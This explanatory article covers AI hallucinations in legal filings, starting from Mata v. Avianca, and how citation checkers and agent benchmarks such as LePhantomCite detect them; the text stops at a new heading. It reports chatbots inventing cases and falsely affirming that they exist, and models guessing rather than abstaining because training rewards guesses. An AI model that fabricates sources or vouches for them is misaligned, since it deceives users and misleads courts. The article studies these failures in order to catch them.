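# Verifying AI-assisted legal reasoning in court

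## What can go wrong when AI helps with legal work

Lawyers, people who represent themselves and some judges use generative AI, software that writes text on request, to research the law and draft documents. It can cite cases that do not exist, or real cases that do not support the point. Verifying AI-assisted legal reasoning means checking the text against its sources to find such errors, ideally before a court relies on them.

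The problem became widely known through *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. Roberto Mata sued the airline over a knee injury from a metal serving cart, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because he had filed it too late. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions about such errors, Mata's lawyers had poor access to federal cases through their research subscription, so they used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and filed a brief citing at least six decisions that no court had issued, with invented quotations. Neither Avianca's lawyers nor the judge, P. Kevin Castel, could find the cases. Castel ordered copies, and Mata's lawyers submitted texts that ChatGPT had also written. Castel dismissed the suit because it was filed too late and, in a separate opinion, fined the two lawyers and their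 firm $5,000. He gave the most weight to the fact that they had stood by the cases after others questioned them.

### How a model writes a citation without looking it up

A chatbot like ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous quantity of text. It writes, as *New sources of inaccuracy*, a conceptual paper on AI hallucinations, explains, by predicting the next most likely word. ("Hallucination" is the usual name for fluent output that is false.)

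Suppose a lawyer asks an AI program for a case on time limits in international air travel. The program writes a likely continuation of the text, without consulting a list of decided cases. In legal writing, a statement on such a point usually ends in a citation, so the program is likely to produce one. Citations tend to open with a surname, so it writes a surname, then "v.", then an airline to fit the subject. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, one of the invented cases in *Mata*, follows this pattern. After the name, the program adds a volume number, the abbreviation of a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year, each plausible given the text before it.

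Often the result is still correct. Famous cases appear so often in the training text that the most likely continuation is also the true one. When a case is obscure, or no suitable case exists, the same process produces text of the same form, so a reader can't tell correct results from false ones by looking. Asking the chatbot doesn't help much, because it generates its answer by the same process. In Mata, ChatGPT generated the statement that the cases "indeed exist" for the plaintiff's lawyers.

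AI models don't stop as often as they should when they have nothing to offer. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) attributes this to training and testing that reward guesses, citing work by Adam Kalai and colleagues. If a test gives a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that always guesses will outscore one that leaves some questions unanswered. In a brief, a wrong guess is worse than a blank because it can reach the judge, whereas a blank only requires the lawyer to do another search.

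In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a collection of documents for passages that match the question, and a language model then uses those passages to write its answer and cites them. A citation copied from a document in the collection at least refers to something real. But the search may miss the right case or return one from the wrong state. The model also still writes by predicting the next word, so it may misstate a suitable opinion or fill a gap in the passages with something from its training. Retrieval should therefore reduce invented cases more than it reduces misdescriptions of real ones.

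### The parts of a citation, and the error possible in each

An authority is any case, statute or other legal source that a writer cites in support of a point. Lawyers in the United States cite cases in a compact form that works like a postal address. A brief might contain this sentence, built on a real California appeal decision:

> Relying on invented cases is "an abuse of the adversary system." *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.*, 114 Cal.App.5th 426, 445 (2025).

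The case name gives the parties. The next three items are the volume (114), the reporter (a series of volumes that prints court opinions, here the fifth series for California's Court of Appeal) and the page where the opinion starts (426). The pincite, 445, is the exact page on which the writer relies. The quoted words come next, followed by the proposition, which is the statement the citation is meant to support. One opinion can have several citations, so two that look unrelated may lead to the same text. *Noland*, for example, also appears in another reporter as 336 Cal. Rptr. 3d 897.

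*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) sorts the citation errors in real court filings into five types, each affecting a particular part of the citation.

| Part of the citation | In the example | What can go wrong | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, reporter, first page | 114 Cal.App.5th 426 | The reference leads to no case | Non-existent citation |
| Case name | *Noland v. Land of the Free* | Name and reference belong to two different cases | Case name mismatch |
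| Pincite | 445 | The case is right but the page does not contain the support | Incorrect pincite |
| Quotation | "an abuse of the adversary system" | The words do not appear in the opinion | Verbatim misquote |
| Proposition | Relying on invented cases is such an abuse | The case exists but does not support the statement | Content misrepresentation |

A fabricated citation may refer to a case that doesn't exist, or it may join a case name to another case's reference. Liu and colleagues give examples of both from the courts. A self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no case. In a suit against Colgate-Palmolive, the plaintiff's lawyer cited a Pennsylvania decision called *Tinch* under the number 2019 WL 1396975. That number is an identifier in Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' subscription database of law, and it belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*, a federal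 case from New York. The mismatch is arguably the worse error, because someone who looks up only the number will find a real opinion and may stop there. A person with a complete database can catch either error without reading any law.

Someone has to open the opinion to discover a wrong pincite, a false quotation or a misstated holding. Liu and colleagues describe a related Ohio case in which the lawyer gave no page number at all, and the court warned that it would disregard case citations without one. Without a page number, the reader has to search the whole opinion for support that may not be there.

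A false quotation can still state the law correctly. A plaintiff in Colorado attributed a sentence about courts' inherent power to sanction bad-faith conduct to *Chambers v. NASCO*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision. *Chambers* is about that power, but the opinion does not contain the sentence. Such quotations presumably get through because readers who know the case find them plausible and don't check them.

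Liu and colleagues consider misrepresented authority, in which a real source is cited for something it does not say or hold, the error most likely to distort the outcome of a case. In a Pennsylvania defamation suit, a defence lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise content and origin of the offending statements. The case is real and the reference is correct, but the opinion does not address that point. Similarly, if a lawyer cited *Mata* for a ban on AI in legal research, the citation would pass every lookup, even though Castel wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool".

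A single filing, or even a single citation, can contain several kinds of error. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists fabricated cases, false quotations and misrepresented cases.

The five types don't cover citing a rule that no longer holds, an error that matters a good deal in law. A citation may be correct in every part even though a later court has overruled the decision or a legislature has rewritten the statute. Charlotin codes this separately as "overturned case law", and applied the code to a lawyer's brief in *Tolbert v. State*, a January 2026 Georgia appeal that also involved false quotations. Lawyers guard against this error with a citator, a service that shows whether later decisions or laws have overruled, reversed or limited an authority.

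AI can also get a case wrong by applying the current text of a statute when an earlier version governs. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) compared 156,650 Thai court decisions with the statute book of September 2026 for *NitiBench+*, a test of AI on Thai law, and found that 50.7% cite law that has since changed. One of their test questions concerns a woman who died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary. Her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused in 2014 because the section then in force did not list siblings among the heirs. An amendment added siblings in 2015. A model that uses the current text can quote and number the section correctly and still wrongly conclude that the sister was entitled to the money.

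The researchers also measured how the version of a section affects the quality of answers. They gave 13 models the correct section in either its old or its current wording and had the answers graded out of ten on the scale of the Thai bar examination. Reading the current wording of an amended section lowered the score by 0.25 points on average. The loss was 0.45 points where the amendment had changed the rule, and there was no loss where it had changed only the wording. The effect is therefore modest overall, but it falls on the questions where the date decides the answer. A reviewer who checks only that the section number exists will not detect this problem.

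### How often models get citations wrong

Fabricated citations are the easiest of these errors to define and have the clearest numbers. Liu and colleagues gave eight successive ChatGPT models, from the first GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, the same 92 requests to draft a legal document. They modelled the requests on real filings in which courts had found invented citations. Each model had at some time been the default for free users, so these are the models a self-represented litigant would most likely have used. The drafts contained over 8,000 case citations. The researchers looked up every one in Westlaw and in CourtListener, the Free Law Project's free collection of opinions, and counted it as hallucinated if it led to no case or if the case name did not match the reference.

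Early GPT-3.5 models got about 25% of their citations wrong by this measure, while the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024 got 1.23% wrong. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, got 6.57% wrong, and the difference from that GPT-4o version is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). Liu and colleagues conclude that the rate is not falling consistently from one generation to the next. That is a fair reading of eight data points, but they do not show that the rate is now rising.

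Documents written with newer models also take more work to check because they contain more citations and cite less famous cases. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had over 500 citations from other sources, compared with 105 for one version of GPT-4o. A more obscure case may well fit the argument better, but it is harder to find, and fewer readers will already know what it holds.

A draft with more citations is more likely to contain a fabricated one. If each citation has the same chance *p* of being fabricated, and the errors are independent, then a draft with *n* citations contains at least one fabrication with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For ten citations, that probability is about 94% at the early GPT-3.5 rate, 12% at the best GPT-4o rate and 49% at the GPT-5.1 rate, even though GPT-5.1 gets 93 citations in 100 right. For twenty citations, it is 22% even at the best GPT-4o rate. These figures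 are rough because real errors probably cluster in particular drafts.

These percentages include only the most obvious errors. Real cases cited for propositions they do not support are counted as correct, as are false quotations and wrong page numbers, so Liu and colleagues call their measure a conservative lower bound.

OpenAI has since replaced all eight models, but tests of more recent ones are not especially reassuring. In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 33 current models answer questions of Thai law from memory. Among the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, only five recalled any Thai law. This finding does not show how often the models invent citations. Thai statutes are also probably much rarer in training text than American cases, so the result may not apply to American case law.

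Demir tested whether language models pick a wrong holding when the right one isn't available, which is closer to the moment a fabrication begins. He used CaseHOLD, a set of passages from American opinions in which a court cites a case and states its holding. The holding is cut out, and a model has to pick it from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir replaced the right answer with a similar holding from a different case and added the option "none of these". The six models he tested still picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of these items. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate, while GPT-6 Luna picked a wrong holding in 67% and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 81%.

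These are inexpensive models, and Demir ran them on the lowest reasoning settings above none, so stronger systems with more time to work might do better. Choosing the wrong answer from a list is also an easier mistake to make than inventing a case, because the wrong answers look so much like the right one. Even so, the result fits the account of guessing given above, and it concerns models that people were using in October 2026. Neither study repeats the drafting experiment of Liu and colleagues, so they provide no newer figure directly comparable to the 6.57%.

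### Tools made for lawyers

Legal publishers sell research tools that use retrieval, and some vendors have marketed theirs as free of hallucinations. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested that claim in *Hallucination-Free?*, first circulated in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025. Demir reports that they found the commercial tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Matthew Dahl and colleagues had earlier found far higher rates for general-purpose chatbots. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), those rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Meta's Llama 2 on questions about federal cases.

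Retrieval seemed to help a great deal but still to leave an error rate that no law firm would accept from a junior lawyer. These numbers are not directly comparable with the 6.57% for GPT-5.1, because Magesh and colleagues counted errors by query, while Liu and colleagues counted them by citation and included only the crudest faults.

The 17% to 33% range is now dated. It describes products from 2024, which vendors have had two years to change, though UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites it as evidence that retrieval systems err. More recent evidence on retrieval in general comes from *NitiBench+*, where 27 of the 33 models scored higher with a search tool over Thai law than without one. The other six scored lower, so a search tool evidently helps only models that can use it.

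Court records confirm that the problem has continued since the early products, but they don't show how often it occurs. In *United States v. Farris*, which a federal appeals court decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI assistant in the Westlaw family. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, quotes the court as saying that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Charlotin lists three fabricated cases in a California federal case from the same month and names the tool as Protégé, an assistant from Westlaw's competitor LexisNexis. Demir notes that in October 2026 a New York federal court dealt with filings whose author had taken propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

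Such entries deserve some caution because they rest largely on what a lawyer told the court, and a lawyer in trouble has a reason to name a respectable product. The entry for another April case lists only "LexisNexis" beside seven fabricated cases, so it is unclear whether an AI feature wrote them or the lawyer used the service for something else.

### What the courts have caught

Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI in more than a passing remark and finds, or implies, that a party relied on hallucinated material. At the end of December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions worldwide, about 90% of them from that year. Charlotin's page showed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. Vaquill found 2,184 there on 12 October,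 and Demir found 2,203 a week later. Of those 2,203 decisions, 1,264 dated from 2026, and in 933 someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

Vaquill's count includes 1,492 entries from the United States. Of these, 885 (59%) involved self-represented people and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The other twenty or so involved experts, judges or others. U.S. entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

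Some errors come from the people who decide cases. According to Charlotin, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award in April 2026 because the award relied on authorities that do not exist. Two weeks later, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in a criminal case in which fabricated citations had come from both the prosecutor and the judge.

These figures cannot give an error rate, because that would require the total number of filings prepared with AI, and as Vaquill points out, nobody knows how many of those went unchallenged. Similarly, the 59% figure would show that self-represented people make more errors than lawyers only if the two groups filed similar numbers of AI-assisted documents. There are still reasons to suspect a real difference. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* suggests that lay users put their questions in everyday terms, or start from a popular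 misconception about the law, and that a model may then build on the mistake. The paper presents this as plausible but does not measure it.

The numerator is also incomplete. An error enters the database only if someone notices it, the judge thinks it worth writing about, and Charlotin hears of the decision. That last step takes time. Of the 2,203 decisions in the database, 1,264 are from 2026. The other 939 are from earlier years, over 200 more than had been listed when 2025 ended. Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed the American lawyer cases for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, said her data went out of date almost immediately.

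A search can expose a fabricated case in a minute, but catching a misrepresented one requires someone to read the opinion and disagree with the brief about what it means. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) cites a count by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors in the database: 53% fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented cases and 20% false quotations. Because misrepresentation is harder to notice, it probably makes up more than 26% of the errors in court filings, but how much more is unknown.

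The count is also generous in places. Charlotin includes some decisions in which a party only alleged the use of AI, which he describes as a judgment call. Of the 587 American entries involving a lawyer, 466 list the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". Inferring that AI was used is usually safe, since a brief full of non-existent cases has few other explanations. But people got citations wrong before chatbots existed. Liu and colleagues ran an AI checker over briefs from 2012 to 2021 and found more than ten mistakes by human authors.

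Other collectors use different criteria. Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached a hundred British cases in October, but it counts both suspected and confirmed cases, so its total is not comparable with that of a list that includes only cases with a court's finding.

The undercount is probably the larger distortion, and one entry illustrates it. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a January 2026 case in Kansas, the court warned a self-represented plaintiff without establishing whether his brief contained any hallucinations. Charlotin ran the brief through a citation checker he had built and reported at least two hallucinations, along with several misrepresentations.

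## Checking that a cited authority exists

Before anyone can argue about what a case holds, someone has to confirm that the case exists and that the citation leads to it. Software called a citation checker can do most of this without a language model by finding each citation in a document and looking it up in legal databases, but deciding what a failed lookup means is harder.

### How a lookup works

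Free Law Project, the non-profit organisation behind CourtListener, offers free software for most of the process and documents it in detail.

The software first extracts the citations from the text. Free Law Project's program for this, eyecite, recognises full citations such as "Bush v. Gore, 531 U.S. 98, 99-100 (2000)". It also recognises the shorter forms that lawyers use afterwards, such as "531 U.S., at 99" or "Id., at 101", where "Id." means the source just cited. Each short form depends on an earlier full citation, so if the full citation is false, every short form that refers back to it is false too.

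Free Law Project developed the program eyecite with Harvard's Library Innovation Lab and has tested it on more than fifty million citations, according to its *Eyecite Citation Extractor*. In the tool's white paper, *eyecite*, Cushman et al. (2021) estimated that it recognises 99.9977% of known citations. The developers built it around published court opinions, though, so it may miss more in filings by people who don't know the citation format. It also recognises only American citations, as the white paper acknowledges. Text from PDFs needs cleaning first. The program's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software, describes routines that remove hidden web formatting and the runs of underscores that PDF conversion often leaves behind.

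Next, the software normalises each citation by rewriting it in the standard form. One brief may have "576 US 644" and another "576 U.S. 644" for the same case. Free Law Project keeps a list of reporters and their known variants, so its software can convert the first form into the second. Some abbreviations are ambiguous. "1 H. 150" could refer to Handy's Ohio Reports, the Hawaii Reports or Hill's New York Reports, and two of these have a case at that volume and page.

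The software then queries a database. Free Law Project opened a lookup service for this in April 2024. Lissner (2024), in *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API*, presented it as a guardrail for people who use AI to write legal text. (An API lets one program send requests to another.) The service covered nearly ten million citations at launch. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* now lists the number as 18,119,492.

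A user can send the service about fifty pages of text at once. It returns a status code for each citation and, where it finds a case, the matching record. It looks up at most 250 citations per request and gives the rest a code for "unprocessed", so a checker that ignores this code could miss citations at the end of a long brief. The service does not look up statutes, law journals or the back-references "Id." and "supra".

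Finally, the software has to check that the name, court and year in CourtListener's record match those in the brief. A code of 200, the ordinary web code for success, means only that CourtListener has an opinion at that volume, reporter and page.

| Result | CourtListener's code | What it means | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 200, and the details agree | The case exists at this reference | Open it to check the page, quotation and proposition |
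| Mismatch | 200, but the details differ | The reference leads to a case, perhaps the wrong one | Look for a typing error, then search by name |
| Ambiguous | 300 | More than one decision fits the reference | Choose by name, court and year |
| Not found | 404 | The form is valid, but CourtListener has no case there | Search elsewhere |
| Unknown reporter | 400 | The text looks like a citation, but the list has no such reporter | Check the abbreviation |
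| Not checked | 429 | The request exceeded a limit | Send the citation again |

Case names are hard to compare because lawyers abbreviate them. A brief may cite "FOP Lodge No. 89" where the database has "Fraternal Order of Police Lodge No. 89". LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) reports a reviewer's test of LawDroid's checker, which relies on CourtListener, on a brief. The checker caught the citations that the reviewer had made up, but it also marked some real ones as invalid because their names contained abbreviations, including *Detroit Free Press Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Justice*.

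The usual remedy is fuzzy matching, which accepts names that are nearly the same. Software may, for example, count the letter changes needed to turn one name into the other. But a high limit also allows false matches. *United States v. Farris* and *United States v. Harris* differ by one letter, and a checker that allowed three changes would treat them as the same case. Comparing the court and year as well helps, since cases with similar names often differ in one or the other.

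### A worked example: 995 F.2d 348

Liu and colleagues illustrate a mismatch between a case name and its citation with *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348. The citation refers to page 348 of volume 995 of the Federal Reporter, second series, which prints decisions of the federal appeal courts. That page falls within a different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* (1993), a civil appeal to the Second Circuit over asbestos injury claims.

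A simple lookup would probably not report a mismatch, because *Malcolm* begins on page 346 and CourtListener files a case under its first page. In one search that Liu and colleagues recorded, their software looked up "130 S. Ct. 608", a page inside the Supreme Court's decision in *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, and received a 404 error. It found the case when it tried the first page, 599.

So a search for 995 F.2d 348 will probably return "not found". Someone with the printed volume would turn back two pages and see the title. Software can do the same by trying page 347 and then page 346, where it should find *Malcolm*. It can then compare the names and report the mismatch.

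Suppose the brief had cited page 346 instead. The lookup would return a 200 with the record for *Malcolm*, and a checker that treated every 200 as valid would accept the citation. Searching for the name alone would also miss the error, because federal courts have decided many cases called *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* and the search would find some of them. The checker therefore has to confirm that the name and number belong to the same case.

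Even a confirmed mismatch may be a human mistake rather than an AI invention. Liu and colleagues found human mistakes in older briefs, including wrong digits and misspelt names. One brief cited *Vela v. City of Houston* at 216 F.3d 659 instead of 276 F.3d 659, and another called *Fuentes v. Shevin* "Fuentes v. Shervin". *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) sensibly treats a wrong detail as an ordinary error if the citation still points to the intended work, and as a fabrication if it identifies a different one. Under this rule, the *Vela* citation is an ordinary error as long as the name, court and year still lead to the right case.

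### Why "not found" does not prove fabrication

CourtListener returns a 404 when it has no case under the citation searched, which happens with many real cases. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from 323 federal appeal briefs dated 2012 to 2021, and 2,854 of them, about 10%, were not in CourtListener. At that rate, a brief with forty genuine citations would have about four that CourtListener couldn't confirm.

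Most of the missing citations use a Westlaw or Lexis number. American courts issue many decisions that no printed reporter includes, and lawyers cite these by numbers such as "2006 WL 644442". CourtListener may well have the decision but not its Westlaw number. In LawNext's test, the checker gave these citations the same warning as the invented ones. This is a serious weakness, because a chatbot can write a plausible Westlaw number as easily as any other, and lawyers cannot use a free database to distinguish real numbers from false ones.

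The full citation often gives a reader another way to find the case. "2006 WL 644442" belongs to *Walters v. Benedict College*, No. 3:04-0952-JFA, from a federal court in South Carolina, and a reader can search for the parties or for the court's own case number, which follows "No." When the lookup failed, the software that Liu and colleagues tested searched the web and found a federal court document that cited *Walters* under the same Westlaw number. It found nothing on Google Scholar and rightly did not count that against the citation.

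A document that repeats a citation shows only that someone else used it, and that person may never have opened the case. A web search for *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* now returns many pages because so many people have written about ChatGPT inventing it. The *Walters* document concerned a lawsuit from 2014, long before chatbots were inventing cases, but a similar result from 2026 would be weaker evidence.

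Cost is another obstacle. Judicial opinions are in the public domain, but PACER, the official system for federal court records, charges by the page. Liu and colleagues cite a law library's estimate that commercial providers routinely bill up to $100 per query. A law firm with a subscription can check most citations that a database lookup returns as not found in a minute, while a self-represented litigant may have no affordable way to do so.

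Free copies of opinions also often lack the page numbers of the printed reporter, because those numbers come from commercial publishers' layouts. In Liu and colleagues' test, 19.9% of the opinions the systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. A checker can confirm that a case without page numbers exists and find the quoted words in it, but it can't determine whether they appear on a cited page such as 608. With *Mohawk*, the software confirmed both quotations but had not resolved the page number after thirty steps. CourtListener also has no citator, so a successful lookup doesn't show whether the case is still good law.

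Researchers who need to show that a source does not exist rely on more than one failed search. For an experiment on fabricated sources, Naboulsi needed questions with no correct citation. He checked each candidate title against four databases, including CourtListener, and rejected it if he found even a partial match. He then ran a second test for works with a similar meaning. He also used a language model with web search to judge whether citations were real. When its searches began to work less well, it failed to confirm real works and tended to label them fabricated.

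The Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* explains that typing errors are common in legal writing and usually small, such as a misspelt name or a wrong digit. But if a reader searches by name, case number and subject, preferably in more than one database, and finds no information about the case at all, there is a real possibility that it was invented.

### Canada's central database

A failed search for a case is stronger evidence that the case does not exist in Canada than it would be in the United States. CanLII, a non-profit that the Federation of Law Societies of Canada maintains, gives free access to judgments from all Canadian courts, and its coverage is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. In *O.K. v Southern Ontario Secondary Schools Association* (2025), Ontario's human rights tribunal observed that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".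 Liu and colleagues point out that no American court could reasonably assume that checking is this simple.

The form of Canadian citations also makes them easier to check. The citation for the tribunal's decision, 2025 HRTO 2715, gives the year, the tribunal and a serial number. Lawyers refer to the decision's paragraphs by number, so a pincite does not depend on any publisher's page layout. An American court could remove two of the obstacles above by numbering its decisions and paragraphs this way, and some state courts already do.

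Liu, Stammbach and Henderson note in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that CanLII does not allow access by automated agents. A person can check one citation there for free, but a developer cannot build an open checker that uses the database to check thousands. CanLII also has gaps in its coverage of older cases, so failing to find a decision from 1985 is much weaker evidence that it does not exist than failing to find one from 2015.

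### Testing AI agents: LePhantomCite

A simple lookup checks only the reference and the name. Developers use agents to handle quotations, holdings and missing cases as well. An agent is a language model that chooses an action, such as a search, and reads the result before choosing the next one. Liu and colleagues built the LePhantomCite benchmark to measure how well agents find the five types of citation error described earlier.

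The benchmark has 1,300 short excerpts. A thousand come from 245 of the appeal briefs from 2012 to 2021, which the researchers chose because they predate the wide use of AI. The other 300 are statements that language models wrote about a case's holding. They come from earlier work by Dahl and colleagues, and the researchers checked each one against Westlaw.

They then inserted errors into the briefs:

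- For non-existent citations, they combined random numbers with the names of reporters that do not exist.
- For mismatches, they swapped in the name or reference of another real case.
- For wrong pincites, they moved the page number to an earlier page of the same opinion.
- For false quotations, a language model replaced a word or two with synonyms.
- For misrepresentations, a language model changed the legal rule itself, for instance by reversing who has to prove a point.

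The finished set contains 1,107 errors, of which 416 are misrepresentations. A second expert reviewed 40 of these and agreed with 95% of the labels.

The agent can take eight kinds of action: look up a citation, search CourtListener, search the web, open an opinion, search within it, read part of it, take notes, or stop to reason. After each action it updates what the researchers call its belief state, a written record that marks every citation, quotation and holding in the excerpt as correct, hallucinated or pending. The agent uses this record as working memory. An earlier design without it lost track of its decisions as the list of actions grew.

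The instructions tell the model to choose the action from which it expects to learn most. In the notation of the paper, this expected information gain is

EIG(θ | action) = I(θ; observation | action, history).

Here θ stands for what the agent doesn't yet know, namely which citations are false. *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much learning one unknown reduces uncertainty about another. If the agent has already confirmed that a case exists, looking it up again has a gain close to zero, while opening the opinion to look for a quotation has a larger gain. The model estimates these values in words rather than calculating them, so the formula works as guidance. Each run ends after at most thirty steps.

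The researchers tested five models in this agent on 390 of the excerpts. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, running the model Opus 4.8. Recall is the share of real errors that a system finds, and precision is the share of its warnings that identify real errors. The last column of the table shows the share of 132 genuine citations missing from CourtListener that each system wrongly flagged.

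| System | Recall | Precision | Missing but genuine citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.4% | 40.8% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 16.9% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.0% | 28.9% | 62.1% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | 10.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 55.1% | 21.1% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.1% | 12.0% | 46.2% |

In a text with 100 errors, GPT-5 would find about 84 and raise about 120 false warnings, while Claude Code would find about 63 and raise about 20. Claude Code has the higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at 68.8% against 55.0% for GPT-5. For a court, though, the better choice depends on whether missing an error is worse than investigating a false warning. Access to sources clearly helped GPT-5, which found only 58.2% of the errors without searches.

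The last column is the most relevant to missing cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated absence from CourtListener as evidence of fabrication about two times in three. GPT-5 more often checked other sources, confirming 40 of the 132 citations that way and leaving another 33 pending, which is the right result when the evidence is insufficient. Claude Code searched for the content of the opinion and flagged the fewest citations. That method can confirm that a case exists but does not verify its Westlaw number, so a real case with an invented number could pass.

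### Which errors the agents missed

GPT-5's recall varied a good deal by type of error.

| Type of error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name mismatch | 100% | 83.8% |
| Incorrect pincite | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Verbatim misquote | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Content misrepresentation | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Claude Code's score for pincites has a printed margin of error of 14 points, which would put the low end of its range below zero. The score roughly fits the system's overall recall, so the misprint is probably in the margin.

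Liu and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that misrepresentation remains the hardest error for every system. Five of the six systems did worst on wrong pincites. GPT-5, for example, found 83.2% of the misrepresentations but only 52.8% of the wrong pincites. The exception, Qwen3.6-27B, scored two points lower on misrepresentation, well within the margin of error. Misrepresentation may still be the hardest type in real filings, where a lawyer might stretch a holding slightly instead of reversing it.

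The researchers attribute the poor results on pincites to missing page numbers. The change in GPT-5's pincite score offers some support for this. The score was only 18.2% in their earlier summary and has since risen to 52.8%, which may be because the current version of the agent has instructions for reading page markers in the text.

Missing page numbers can't be the whole explanation, however. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave models the text of the cited page, so they did not have to find it. When he replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the fourteen configurations he tested caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When he changed only the page, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. His models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both newer than the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in LePhantomCite. Models evidently detect the wrong case far more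 easily than the wrong page of the right case.

The thirty-step limit also lowered GPT-5's recall. GPT-5 reached the limit in 29.5% of the excerpts, and 36.7% of the errors it missed were in runs that ended before it had checked the citation. A higher limit would presumably help, but GPT-5 also wasted some of its steps. In 39.7% of the excerpts it looked up the same citation more than once, often after a search had failed, when it might have drawn a conclusion instead. Another 30.6% of the missed errors came from unreliability, such as stopping early or returning the answer in the wrong format. Claude Code rarely repeated a lookup, but 21.5% of its calls to CourtListener were invalid because it guessed at commands without first checking which ones were available.

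These budgets look small compared with real filings. Half of the excerpts contain at most two case citations, while the longest brief in the collection has 193 pages and over 1,000 citations. The researchers expect both the waste and the unreliability to get worse in documents that large.

The perfect score on non-existent citations also deserves caution. The researchers made these citations with reporters that don't exist, so a lookup service can reject them on the abbreviation alone. Chatbots usually name real reporters, as ChatGPT did in *Mata*, and a false page number in a real reporter produces the same 404 as a gap in the database. LePhantomCite also leaves the missing citations unaltered, so it contains no invented Westlaw numbers, which are probably the hardest fabrications to expose with free sources. Liu and colleagues describe the benchmark as a lower bound on the difficulty of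 the task.

### Why most warnings can be false

The precision figures from LePhantomCite do not apply to ordinary filings, because the benchmark has 1,107 errors in 1,300 short excerpts and errors are far rarer in most briefs. The same checker has lower precision when errors are rarer.

Suppose a court receives filings with 1,000 citations, of which 20 are false. A checker that finds 84% of false citations and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones would flag about 17 false citations and 98 genuine ones.

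- It flags 84% of the 20 false citations, which is about 17.
- It also flags 10% of the 980 genuine citations, which is 98.
- Of its 115 warnings, about 17 are right, so its precision is about 15%.

In general, if *p* is the share of citations that are false, *r* the recall and *f* the share of genuine citations that the checker flags, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

False warnings outnumber true ones here because there are 49 genuine citations for every false one, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces many false warnings. If only 10 of the 1,000 citations were false, precision would drop to about 8%.

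A false-alarm rate of 10% is a realistic assumption. Liu and colleagues could not find about that share of genuine citations in CourtListener, so a checker that treated every 404 as a fabrication would have roughly this false-alarm rate from missing records alone. Verma tested whether citations supported a claim, not whether they existed. In that test, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning wrongly flagged 13.1% of valid citations in court opinions. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only 4.1%, but it also caught the fewest wrong pages.

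Reducing false alarms improves precision much more than raising recall does. In the example, a checker that found all 20 false citations would still have a precision of only 17%. If the false-alarm rate fell to 1% instead, precision would rise to about 63%. One way to achieve this is to check every flagged citation against a second database before anyone sees the warning. If that search cleared nine in ten of the false alarms and none of the true ones, about 10 false warnings would remain beside the 17 true ones. However, the second database would usually be commercial, which is a difficulty for a free checker.

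With the same numbers, a clean result is fairly informative. The checker passes about 885 citations, of which about three are false. A citation that passes therefore has roughly a 1 in 280 chance of being false, compared with 1 in 50 before the check. A flagged citation has about a 1 in 7 chance of being false, so a flag is a good reason to open the source but a poor basis for accusing anyone of inventing the citation.

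## Checking that the authority supports the claim

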